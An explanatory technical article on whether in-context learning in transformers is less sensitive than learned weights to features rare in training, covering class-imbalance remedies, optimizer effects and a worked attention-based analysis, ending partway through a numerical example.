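# Whether in-context learning copes better than learned weights with features that are rare in training data

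## What does it mean for in-context learning to be less sensitive to rare features?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to work out an answer from material in its prompt, the text it receives as input, without changing its weights, the numbers stored inside it. Neural networks ordinarily learn more slowly, through training that adjusts the weights over a great many examples. Networks that learn this way are known to tend to do badly on whatever their training data seldom contained. In October 2023 three researchers argued that in-context learning is less prone to this weakness. How much less prone depends on what is rare, where it is rare, and how one measures the harm.

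Suppose a hardware wholesaler trains a small model on its old sales slips. Bolts, at 2 dollars, appear on thirty thousand slips, and a certain valve spring, at 9 dollars, appears on thirty. A clerk asks the model for the price of the valve spring. With nothing else in the prompt, the model can use only the little it learned from those thirty slips, and its answer may well shift toward the price of a more common item. The clerk then asks again, this time pasting in ten recent slips, eight for bolts and two for valve springs. The model can now get the price from the prompt instead of its weights, but it still has to pick out the relevant slips.

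The second attempt is easier because the clerk has given the model the answer. Anyone comparing the two ways of learning has to take that into account.

### Answering from memory and answering from the prompt

In-weights learning stores an association in the model's weights during training, so the model can use it when the prompt does not contain it. In-context learning uses examples or information in the prompt to answer a query, without changing the weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested in-context learning in OpenAI's GPT-3. They put as many worked examples into the prompt as would fit, typically 10 to 100, and called this few-shot learning. One-shot learning uses a single example and zero-shot learning uses only an instruction, also without weight updates. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, add that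 the examples may show a pattern that did not appear in training.

Most trained models can do some of each, so a correct answer does not by itself show which kind of learning produced it. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tests them separately, using images of handwritten characters. The test of in-weights learning keeps the labels from training and leaves the queried character out of the prompt, so the model can only answer from memory. The test of in-context learning uses characters the model has never seen and randomly assigns them the labels 0 and 1 in every new prompt, so memory can't help. The wholesaler could run a similar test by changing the price of the valve spring to 4 dollars on the pasted slips. An answer of 4 would show that the model used the slips, while an answer of 9 would show that it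 relied on memory.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, give the cleanest formal version of the split. Their in-weight predictor, g, is a table with one entry for every possible item. Training fills in the entries, and g looks up the queried item and ignores the rest of the prompt. Their in-context predictor, h, builds its answer only out of the labels in the prompt. Leaving aside a small constant that keeps every label possible, it computes

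h = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + a_L y_L,

where y₁ to y_L are the labels in the prompt and each weight a is larger the more closely that example's item resembles the queried one. The full model is a blend, f = αg + (1 − α)h, with α somewhere between 0 and 1 and free to differ from prompt to prompt. The two predictors fail in different places. A table entry that rests on thirty slips may be poor. And if no slip in the prompt concerns valve springs, h can only average the prices of other things.

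### How a transformer reads its prompt

The transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, takes its input as a series of tokens. These are words or pieces of words in a language model and whole items in a simplified transformer. Each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the network can calculate with. Training sets a language model's embeddings along with its other weights. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) therefore class word embeddings as purely in-weights, with later layers adding information from the context. This matters for rare words because the network has to start with whatever embeddings training produced for them.

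Attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gave it the form described here. The token receiving information has a vector called the query. Each token it can receive information from has a key, to compare with the query, and a value, to pass on. The network scores each match by multiplying the query and key number by number, adding up the products (a dot product), and dividing by a constant that depends on the length of the vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share.

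In the example of the ten slips, let the values be the prices, which are 9 dollars for a valve spring and 2 dollars for a bolt. Before any training, all match scores might be zero. Every slip then gets a tenth of the attention, the two valve-spring slips get 0.2 between them, and the output is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.40 dollars. This is closer to the bolt price because there are more bolt slips. If the valve-spring slips have a match score of 2 while the bolts stay at 0, the valve springs' share rises to about 0.65 and the output to 6.54 dollars. At a match score of 5, the share is 0.97 and the output is 8.82 dollars. A feature's attention score is the combined share of attention on all prompt tokens that carry it, and this score determines how good the answer is.

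Gradient descent is the procedure that changes the match scores. It starts from some setting of the weights, θ, and a loss L(θ), a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on average over the training data. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the weights a little the opposite way,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this thousands or millions of times.

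Gradient descent shapes both in-context learning and what the model stores in its weights. In-context learning doesn't change the weights when the model answers a query, but the model's ability to find the relevant example in its prompt is stored in the weights during training. If few training prompts include valve springs, the model gets little practice at matching a valve-spring query to valve-spring examples. It is therefore not obvious in advance that in-context learning should avoid the problem with rare features.

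### The claim and its origin

In *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023) studied how a very small transformer acquires in-context learning. They write that, "somewhat remarkably", "in-context learning is less sensitive to imbalanced features", and that the model can reach near-zero error on queries about a rare feature. The sentence appears in both the preprint of 10 October 2023 and the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024.

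Here, a "feature" is one of K fixed, mutually perpendicular input vectors, so no feature resembles any other. Every token in a prompt is a copy of one of these vectors. A feature is dominant if its probability stays constant as K grows, and under-represented, or rare, if its probability is of order 1/K. If one dominant feature always accounts for half of the tokens and the others divide the rest equally, each rare feature has a probability of 5 percent when K = 11 and 0.05 percent when K = 1,001. The rule that produces the labels changes with every prompt.

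Just before the claim, Huang and colleagues remark that skewed data are common in practice and that it is typically hard to train models to do well on features that appear rarely in the data. They cite two papers on class imbalance, a large difference in the number of training examples between classes. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes datasets in which a few classes have most of the examples and networks do poorly on the rest. *Remix* (Chou, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes networks whose predictions favor the majority classes. The usual remedy is re-balancing, which is any method that raises the influence of the rare classes.

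Both cited works study image classifiers, where a class is a category of output, such as a species of butterfly, and the weights have to store what its members look like. In the theory, a feature is an input with no lasting label. Calling in-context learning "less sensitive" therefore compares two different tasks as well as two ways of learning.

### Where the rarity sits

A thing can be rare in three places, and being rare in one does not make it rare in the others.

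A feature can be rare across training prompts. For example, the wholesaler might train its model on bundles of slips, each bundle ending in a query, with valve springs in only a few of the bundles. When a valve spring does appear, the model receives a good description of it but has had little practice at looking valve springs up. Huang and colleagues' claim concerns this case. They draw the examples and the query from the same skewed distribution, so a feature that is rare across training is also rare within the typical prompt, although a long enough prompt will still contain many copies of it.

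A class or token can also be rare in all of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Examples include obscure surnames, the names of little-used chemicals, and what Anand and colleagues call undertrained tokens, which are vocabulary entries the model has barely been trained on. In these cases the embedding itself may be poor, and putting the word in a prompt doesn't improve it.

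Both of these are forms of training skew, meaning unequal frequency in the training data. Researchers often model it with a Zipfian distribution, in which the r-th most common item has probability proportional to 1/r^α. Singh and colleagues (2023) vary the skew of their image classes this way in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. At α = 0, all items are equally common. With a thousand items, the most common one makes up about 13 percent of the data at α = 1 and the least common about 0.013 percent. At α = 2, the most common item makes up 61 percent.

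Papers differ a good deal in what they count as rare. Anand and colleagues treat roughly the least frequent 10 percent of tokens as the tail of a distribution. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) make the extreme assumption that the model never sees the same rare token twice, so there is nothing to memorise. A feature of probability 1/K in the theory of Huang and colleagues is less rare than that, since it recurs throughout training.

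Prompt skew is unequal frequency among the examples within one prompt. If a clerk pastes in 98 slips for bolts and two for valve springs, the prompt is skewed, regardless of what the model saw in training. The labels can also be skewed. For example, someone who wants a model to spot abusive messages might show it nineteen harmless messages and one abusive one.

The same kind of ratio can measure skew in training data and in a prompt. Chou and colleagues define the imbalance ratio of a training set as the size of its largest class divided by the size of its smallest. *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (2025) uses the corresponding ratio for the examples in a prompt, dividing the probability of the most likely item by that of the least likely. For the wholesaler's bolts and valve springs, the training ratio is 30,000 to 30, or 1,000, while the ratio in the clerk's ten slips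 is 8 to 2, or 4. An item that is rare in training can be common in a prompt, and vice versa. For example, a word invented this morning can make up half a prompt.

### Three ways to measure sensitivity

Huang and colleagues do not define "sensitive", but the quantities in their theorem suggest how to. One is the final error on rare items, the error that remains when training ends. For feature k they write it as

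L_k(θ) = ½ E[(ŷ − y)² | the query is feature k],

half the average squared gap between the prediction ŷ and the true label y, over queries about that feature alone. In a classification task the share of wrong answers does the same job. The restriction to one feature matters, because an overall average can hide almost anything. If 95 percent of queries concern common items and the model gets 1 percent of them wrong, while it gets 40 percent of the rare ones wrong, the overall error is still just under 3 percent.

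The extra training time for rare items is how many more steps they take than common items to get their error below a chosen threshold. It is infinite if the rare items never reach it.

The ratio of rare-item error to common-item error measures how unevenly a method treats the two. A ratio of 1 means that rarity makes no difference to the error. The ratio can mislead because it doesn't show how large the errors are. A method that gets half of both common and rare items wrong has a ratio of 1. A method with errors of 0.001 percent on common items and 0.1 percent on rare ones has a ratio of 100, although both error rates would be acceptable to most people.

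A method can look good on one of these measures and bad on another. The figures below, which are invented, describe two methods after 100,000 training steps, with a threshold of 20 percent for the training time.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Final error, common items | 1% | 10% |
| Final error, rare items | 4% | 15% |
| Ratio of rare to common error | 4 | 1.5 |
| Steps to reach 20% error, common items | 1,000 | 2,000 |
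| Steps to reach 20% error, rare items | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| Extra steps for rare items | 49,000 | 1,000 |

Method B performs more evenly across common and rare items, and it becomes usable on rare items much sooner. At step 10,000, B is the better choice for rare items, because A's error on them is still above 20 percent. By step 100,000, A is better on both kinds of item and makes far fewer mistakes on the rare ones. Its ratio of rare-item error to common-item error is worse only because it makes so few mistakes on common items.

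Huang and colleagues base their claim on the final error, which their theorem shows is close to zero for both the rare features and the dominant one. The same theorem allows much more training time for the rare features.

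## Why do trained weights do badly on what is rare, and what do the remedies fix?

A network trained on skewed data can fail on a rare class for three different reasons. Training may have hardly begun to fit the class. There may be too few examples to show what its members have in common. Or the network may have learned all it can about the class and still predict the common one, because that prediction is usually right. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between the difficulty of generalising from a few samples and the bias toward dominant labels. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

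### When betting on the common class pays

Suppose the wholesaler inspects 1,000 returned parts, of which 950 are sound and 50 are cracked. A program that labels every part sound is right 95 percent of the time but finds none of the cracked ones.

A much better program can have nearly the same fault. Let a gauge give each part a reading. Readings for sound parts follow a bell curve centred on 0, readings for cracked parts follow one centred on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A part is more likely to be cracked than sound when

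0.05 × p(reading | cracked) > 0.95 × p(reading | sound),

which works out as a reading above 1 + ½ ln 19, or about 2.47. No other rule that uses the gauge has a higher overall accuracy.

| Rule | Sound parts right | Cracked parts right | Overall accuracy | Average of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call every part sound | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Call it cracked above 2.47 | 99% | 32% | 96% | 66% |
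| Call it cracked above 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The most accurate rule misses 34 of the 50 cracked parts because maximizing overall accuracy means being cautious about calling anything cracked. Slow training and scarce data aren't the cause, since the rule uses the exact curves for both kinds of part. With the cut moved to 1, the rule finds 42 cracked parts instead of 16, but it wrongly flags about 151 sound parts instead of about 6. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious a missed crack is. Most of the image benchmarks below test on equally many examples of every class, which amounts to treating all classes as equally important.

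### What a handful of examples cannot show

Scarce data would be a problem even for someone who cared equally about every class. An average over n independent observations has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the spread of a single observation. If discounts make the price on a slip vary by about a dollar, the standard error of the average price is about 18 cents for the valve spring, which has thirty slips, and about half a cent for the bolt, which has thirty thousand.

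Images are worse, because a network has to work out which aspects of them matter. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes a dataset with 6,472 images of its most frequent species and 5 of its least frequent. If all five images show a snake on gravel, a network can fit them perfectly by recognising gravel. This is overfitting, in which the network gets its training examples right for reasons that do not carry over to new ones. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that test examples of rare classes remain widely scattered in the network's internal representation, so a boundary that fits the few training examples may cut through the middle of the class.

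### A small share of the gradient

The average loss that training minimises is a weighted sum of the losses of the C classes,

L(θ) = π₁L₁(θ) + π₂L₂(θ) + … + π_C L_C(θ),

where π_k is the share of the data that belongs to class k. The gradient has the same weighting. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the effect with a toy problem in which each class has a single weight w_k of its own and a loss of ½w_k². Gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

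w_k(t) = (1 − ηπ_k)^t w_k(0).

With η = 1 and shares of 95 and 5 percent, the common class's weight falls below 1 percent of its starting value in 2 steps, while the rare class's weight takes 90. A larger learning rate does not fix this, because training becomes unstable on the most common class once η goes much above that class's 1/π.

In a real network the classes also share weights, so training on the common class can change those weights in ways that hurt the rare one. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) links the late learning of minority classes to an initial drop in their recall, the fraction of a class's examples that the model gets right. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) proves that under strong imbalance, gradient descent on the whole dataset at first mainly learns the majority. The minority's features improve later, once progress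 on the majority no longer dominates training.

### Infrequent words under gradient descent and Adam

In their main experiment, from February 2024, Kunstner and colleagues train GPT2-Small, a 12-layer transformer, to predict the next token in Wikipedia text. They sort the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens by frequency and split it into ten groups that each make up about a tenth of the text, so the first group contains a few very common tokens and the last contains a great many rare ones. They then track each group's loss under two optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a batch of the data. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient.

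Stochastic gradient descent lowers the loss on common tokens but makes little or no progress on rare ones. After 15,000 steps, the loss on the rarest tenth of the text is still higher than before training. Adam makes progress on all ten groups, from the most common tokens to the rarest. The difference matters more for language than for the cracked parts because rare tokens together make up a large part of any text, so a model that fails to learn them also has a high average loss.

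A correlation with frequency could have other explanations, such as rare words being harder to predict, so Kunstner and colleagues also added an imbalance to an otherwise easy task. They started with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added 10,240 new classes of five images each. Every new image was a copy of an old one with a small barcode in the corner, and the digit and barcode together determined the class. Half of the images now belonged to common classes and half to rare ones. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both. Full-batch gradient descent computes every step from the entire dataset, so random variation between batches could not have caused this failure. The barcodes were also easy enough to learn, since both methods reached negligible error within 200 steps when the dataset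 contained only the barcoded classes, all equally frequent.

To find out which part of Adam helps, the researchers tried sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. It behaved much like Adam. Rescaling the whole gradient without changing its direction had a smaller effect. Sign descent helps in the toy problem because gradients of 0.05w and 0.95w have the same sign.

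They also proved a result for a linear model with a softmax output, trained in continuous time, as if each step were infinitely small. Every example of class k is the same vector, and the vectors of different classes are perpendicular. Starting from weights of zero, the loss on class k under gradient descent shrinks in proportion to

1/(π_k t).

Under sign descent, the loss on class k shrinks exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on π_k, the class's share of the data. Gradient descent, by contrast, takes 19 times as long to reach a given low loss on a class with 5 percent of the data as on a class with 95 percent. For the wholesaler's bolts and valve springs, the factor would be 1,000.

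The inputs in this model have the same geometry as the features of Huang and colleagues, but here each one has a permanent label that the weights must store. This makes the model useful for understanding in-weights learning, though Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that it favours sign descent. They also point out that imbalance alone does not slow gradient descent. If every example were perpendicular to every other, including those in its own class, the model would fit all examples at the same speed regardless of class frequency. In their linear experiments, gradient descent did fit the rare classes if it ran long enough, so the result shows that these classes need much more training time. The result concerns training loss and is limited evidence about errors on new examples, although the GPT2 experiment showed the same pattern on held-out text.

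Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, study an even simpler model that learns only how often each token occurs, regardless of context. The gap between the optimizers still persists, because gradient descent makes only tiny updates to the scores of rare tokens.

Adam reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), a network trained with Adam to store facts of steeply falling frequency remains better on common facts than on rare ones. Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across the directions of a weight matrix, does well on the rare facts after 2,000 steps and nearly reaches its ceiling by 5,000. Most of that benefit remains when Muon trains only the feed-forward layers and the matrices that determine what information attention passes on. Much less remains when it trains only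 the query and key matrices, which determine how much weight attention gives each token. The difficulty with rare items therefore lies mostly in storing the association, at least in this task. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) adds a possible reason for Muon's advantage. As the data became more skewed, a measure of the loss's curvature along the training path rose from 1.63 to 2.38 for Adam and only from 1.00 to 1.25 for Muon.

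Rare tokens are also at a disadvantage as inputs, which Kunstner and colleagues mention but do not study. *TIDE* (2026) shows that the total squared gradient a rare token's embedding receives during training is at most proportional to the token's frequency. The embedding of a token seen only once has had almost no chance to move away from its random starting point.

### Rare tokens in a large training run

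Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured when a language model learns individual tokens. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and repeatedly recorded its loss on a fixed set of held-out tokens, each in its own context. The loss on a single token tends to stay flat, drop fairly abruptly and then level off. They fitted each curve with

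ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ[1 − σ(λ(t − τ))],

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped function, ℓ_post is the final level, Δ is the size of the drop and λ its steepness. The learning time τ is the midpoint of the drop.

The model learns rare tokens substantially later than common ones, and average learning time falls with small fluctuations as token frequency rises across the whole frequency range. Since the run used Adam, this is evidence from a fairly large model that Adam does not make rare and common tokens equally quick to learn.

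Rarity may not fully explain the delay. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the model was also late to learn tokens in code and reasoning problems, and tokens it can predict only from a long stretch of preceding text. Rare tokens may be overrepresented among these. The barcode experiment is better evidence than the language-model run that rarity itself causes the delay, but the language-model run better supports the claim that the delay occurs at scale.

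### Showing rare examples more often, or making them count for more

Resampling changes how often training uses each example. Random oversampling repeats examples from rare classes, and undersampling leaves out examples from common ones. To balance the classes completely, one can pick a class at random and then an example from it, so that each example of class c has probability

1/(C n_c)

of being the next one drawn, where n_c is the number of examples in the class. In the inspection data, each cracked part would then come up 19 times as often as each sound one.

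Inverse-frequency weighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies the loss of every example in class c by

w_c = N/(C n_c),

where N is the size of the dataset. On average this produces the same gradient as balanced sampling. Both methods tackle the small gradient share, and they also move the decision rule. In the gauge example they would shift the cut from 2.47 to 1, with all the false alarms that brings. They do nothing for scarce data and can make its effects worse, since the training now leans heavily on the accidents of a few examples. As Cui and colleagues note, repeating examples invites overfitting, and discarding common ones may throw away images that the network needed for learning good features.

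Cui and colleagues' own remedy, class-balanced loss, starts from the observation that the thousandth photograph of a common object adds less than the tenth. They suppose that a class has M distinct prototypes and that each new example either duplicates one already seen or adds a new one. If the examples so far cover E_(n−1) prototypes on average, the next one is a duplicate with probability E_(n−1)/M. This gives

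E_n = 1 + βE_(n−1) = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β), with β = 1 − 1/M,

and the loss of each example gets the weight 1/E_n. Setting β to 0 means no re-weighting, and letting it approach 1 gives inverse-frequency weights. With β = 0.999, the 30,000 bolt slips have an effective number of 1,000 and the 30 valve-spring slips one of 29.6. A valve-spring slip then counts 34 times as much as a bolt slip instead of 1,000 times.

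The milder weights usually work better. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, compared them on CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with images removed so that class sizes fall steeply. The table gives percent accuracy over all classes at three ratios of largest to smallest class size.

| Loss | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
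|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 45.5 | 41.6 | 36.8 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 47.7 | 38.2 | 25.3 |
| Inverse square-root weights | 47.9 | 42.5 | 35.7 |
| Class-balanced loss | 48.1 | 43.3 | 39.1 |
| Weights that equalise class losses | 52.6 | 47.9 | 43.1 |

Inverse-frequency weights help at a ratio of 50, but at 200 they lower the score by more than 11 points. The last row is the paper's own method, which adjusts the weights throughout training to keep the classes' weighted losses about equal and gives extra weight to classes that appear in few batches. When Kunstner and colleagues re-weighted the loss for gradient descent, inverse-frequency weights (1/π_k) also failed to help on some problems, while the gentler 1/√π_k consistently did better than no weighting.

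Oversampling can still help, particularly when a model has already learned something about the rare classes. In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) took trained models that accept both images and text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on ten common and ten rare classes. Recall on the rare classes could fall well below its level before fine-tuning. On a set of bird photographs with one image per rare species, it was 40.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 57.4 percent when the researchers repeated the rare images until the classes were equal in size. Overall recall also rose, from 66.2 to 74.1 percent.

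### Changing the scores

Other remedies work on the scores, or logits, that a classifier gives to the classes before the softmax turns them into probabilities.

The margin loss known as LDAM (label-distribution-aware margin) makes training harder for rare classes, in the hope that the result will hold up on new examples. It subtracts a margin m_y from the score f_y of the correct class y:

loss = −log[ e^(f_y − m_y) / (e^(f_y − m_y) + Σ e^(f_j)) ],

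where the sum runs over the other classes and m_y is proportional to 1/n_y^(1/4). The margin for a class with 30 examples is 5.6 times the margin for a class with 30,000. A rare class's score has to win by a clear distance during training, which leaves some room for new examples that look a little different. This is the one standard remedy aimed mainly at scarce data. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) objects that the margin packs the examples of a class more tightly together without enlarging the region that a rare class occupies.

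Logit adjustment deals with the decision rule. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a well-trained classifier gives to class y is proportional to p(x | y)π_y, where x is the input. Dividing by π_y removes the advantage that a class has simply from being common. In terms of scores, the classifier picks the class with the largest

f_y − τ log π_y,

where τ is usually 1 and sets the strength of the correction. For the returned parts, this adds 3.00 to the score for cracked and 0.05 to the score for sound. The difference of 2.94 is exactly what moves the cut from 2.47 to 1. The adjustment needs no retraining, so anyone can apply it to a finished model, and a user can choose a smaller τ if false alarms are expensive.

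*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that the correction gives unbiased predictions only if the original scores match the true probabilities in the training data. A network that has barely learned what a crack looks like may score it far too low for a shift of 2.94 to correct. The derivation also assumes that training and test examples of a class come from the same distribution, which is hard to ensure in practice with five training images of snakes on gravel.

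Balanced softmax builds the same correction into training:

loss = −log[ π_y e^(f_y) / Σ π_c e^(f_c) ],

where the sum runs over all classes. During training the common classes get a head start from their π, so the network need not build their frequency into its own scores. At test time the user drops the π and compares the raw scores.

### Retraining only the last layer

An image classifier has many layers that turn the image into features, here meaning a list of numbers that describes it, and a last layer that turns those numbers into class scores. Classifier retraining first trains the whole network on the skewed data, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on batches in which all classes are equally likely. By then the common classes have already shaped the features, and the last layer gets gradients more evenly from all classes.

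Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, combined this with balanced softmax in both stages and tested it on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100. The table gives accuracy in percent for classes with more than 100 training images, 21 to 100, and 20 or fewer.

| Method | Over 100 images | 21 to 100 | 20 or fewer | All classes |
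|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 65.9 | 36.2 | 9.9 | 37.3 |
| Margin loss, with re-weighting late in training | 65.5 | 39.6 | 14.4 | 39.8 |
| Ordinary loss, then classifier retraining | 64.7 | 39.3 | 14.8 | 39.6 |
| Balanced softmax | 61.9 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced softmax, then classifier retraining | 57.2 | 41.0 | 25.1 | 41.1 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, accuracy rises by 15 points on the rarest classes and falls by nearly 9 on the most common, and the average over all classes improves by under 4. On a larger collection, ImageNet-LT, the retraining step raised accuracy on the rarest classes by 6.9 points but lowered overall accuracy. The step trains only 6,400 weights on CIFAR-100-LT and takes a few minutes. But even the best method in the table recognises only a quarter of the images from the rarest classes, against more than half of those from the most common.

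Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, with and without logit adjustment in the loss. To judge the features separately from the last layer, they classified each test image by its nearest neighbours in feature space. On the rarest ImageNet-LT classes, this accuracy was 66.1 percent without the adjustment and 66.4 percent with it. The adjustment hardly changed the features, so nearly all of its benefit came from a better-placed decision boundary.

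The same researchers separated skew in the fine-tuning data from skew that the model had inherited from pretraining. Logit adjustment largely corrected the fine-tuning skew, but classes that had been scarce in pretraining still did worse, even when the loss also included an estimate of each class's frequency in pretraining. If the model's features do not distinguish two classes, raising the score of one only replaces one kind of error with another.

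### Can a remedy supply missing information?

Suppose the price of the valve spring rose to 11 dollars last week and all thirty slips in the training data are older. Repeating those slips, weighting them more heavily, requiring a larger margin or retraining the last layer won't teach the model the new price. These methods change how training uses the slips or how the model's scores become an answer, but they add no information about valve springs.

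Oversampling the bird photographs raised recall by nearly 17 points with no new images because the models had already learned about birds in pretraining. Fine-tuning had suppressed that knowledge, but it was still in the weights, so Ben Baruch and colleagues could recover a similar amount of recall without retraining by giving the skewed model a differently worded description of the classes. The best alternative wording brought rare-class recall to 59.5 percent.

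Synthetic oversampling is a harder test, because it does create examples that were not in the dataset. The best-known method, SMOTE, picks an example x_i from a rare class and one of its nearest neighbours x_j from the same class, and makes a new one on the line between them:

x_new = x_i + u(x_j − x_i), with u between 0 and 1.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) credits interpolating between examples with reducing the overfitting that exact copies cause. Interpolation adds the assumption that anything between two members of a class is also a member. Where that is true, it can help with scarce data. But from two slips at $9.00 and $9.40, it can only produce prices between those two, never $11.

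Some methods use data from common classes to help a network learn rare ones. Chou and colleagues' Remix blends examples from different classes and gives the rarer class more weight in the label. Other systems train an image generator on all classes together because, as Gao and colleagues explain, a rare class often has too few images to train one by itself. CMO pastes pieces of rare-class images onto pictures from common classes. Seeing a rare bird against many backgrounds teaches a network that the background is irrelevant, which it could not learn from one photograph of the bird. In the ImageNet-LT results that Wang, Tong and colleagues collected, CMO reaches 20.5 percent accuracy on the rarest classes, compared with 8.3 percent for their own re-weighting of the ordinary loss. The CMO figure comes from an earlier publication, so the training conditions may differ, but the gap is large.

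That adds real information about backgrounds, but not about the bird. It can also mislead. Terven and colleagues added artificial examples near the boundary between each class and its strongest competitor. Accuracy on the rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT was about four points lower than with plain classifier retraining. A rare class's strongest competitor is often a common class, so the artificial examples lay close to the common class and moved the boundary the wrong way.

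A generator trained on other data is an exception. Gao and colleagues describe systems that produce images of rare objects from text prompts. If the generator has seen many such objects elsewhere, its images can give the classifier information that the original dataset lacked. For the valve spring, the equivalent would be a slip from this week, which the wholesaler could add to the training data or a clerk could paste into the prompt.

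## What has been proved about rare features in the prompt?

Even when the relevant information is in the prompt, the model still has to find it. Huang and colleagues claim that a model can learn to do this even for rare features, based on a theorem about a transformer simple enough that its error has an exact formula.

### The data and the model

The K perpendicular features, v₁ to v_K, all have length 1. A prompt consists of N input tokens, x₁ to x_N, and a query x_q. All of them are independent draws, with probability p_k of getting v_k each time. Every prompt also gets its own rule w, a vector of random numbers that have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The label of a token is its dot product with the rule,

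y_i = w · x_i,

with no noise.

The rule amounts to a price list with K entries, one for each feature. The labels can be negative, so they are more like amounts above or below an average price. In the wholesaler example, each training prompt is like a bundle of slips from a different day, with all prices redrawn at random overnight. Two slips for the same part always agree within a bundle, but one day's prices don't help predict the next day's, so there is no use in storing them in the weights.

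The transformer has one layer with a single attention head. The query cannot attend to itself. The query and key weights form one matrix, Q, which compares input vectors and ignores labels. The value weight stays at 1 throughout, so each token passes on its label unchanged. Token i then receives the share of attention

attn_i = exp(x_iᵀQx_q) / Σ_j exp(x_jᵀQx_q).

Only Q changes during training. It starts at zero, which gives every token the same attention, and gradient descent adjusts it to reduce

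L(Q) = ½ E[(ŷ − w · x_q)²],

where ŷ is the prediction. The average runs over all possible prompts and rules, as if the training set were infinite, so there is no overfitting and no random variation between batches.

Huang and colleagues point out that fixing so much of the model in advance weakens it very little, since the smallest loss the simplified model can reach shrinks exponentially as K grows.

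### From attention to error

The prediction is the sum of the labels, each multiplied by its share of attention. Tokens with the same feature have the same label, so they can be grouped:

ŷ = Attn₁(w · v₁) + Attn₂(w · v₂) + … + Attn_K(w · v_K),

where Attn_k is the attention score of feature k. If the query is feature k, the right answer is w · v_k, and the prediction is right for every rule only if Attn_k is 1. What looks like a regression problem is really a lookup. The model has to find the tokens equal to the query and copy their label.

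The error on such a query is

ŷ − w · v_k = w · (Σ_m Attn_m v_m − v_k).

The next step is to square this and average over the rule. The attention scores stay the same as w varies, because Q ignores labels. The entries of w are uncorrelated with variance 1, so the average of (w · u)² is the squared length of u, for any fixed vector u. And because the features are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives that squared length:

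E[(ŷ − y)²] = (1 − Attn_k)² + Σ_(m≠k) Attn_m².

The first term comes from the missing part of the right label, and the second from the wrong labels mixed in. If a share s of the attention goes to wrong features, the expected squared error is 2s² when one feature receives all of it, and only a little over s² when it spreads evenly over many. Stray attention therefore increases the error more when one feature is dominant, because much of it goes to that feature.

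### An example with 1,000 tokens

Let K = 100 and N = 1,000. The dominant feature has p₁ = 0.5, and the other 99 have probabilities of about 0.00505 each. A typical prompt then contains about 500 copies of the dominant feature and 5 of each rare one.

Before training, each feature's attention score is simply its share of the prompt. The starting loss, half the expected squared error, is

½[(1 − 0.00505)² + 0.5² + 98 × 0.00505²] ≈ 0.62

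for a query about a rare feature, and

½[(1 − 0.5)² + 99 × 0.00505²] ≈ 0.13

for a query about the dominant one.

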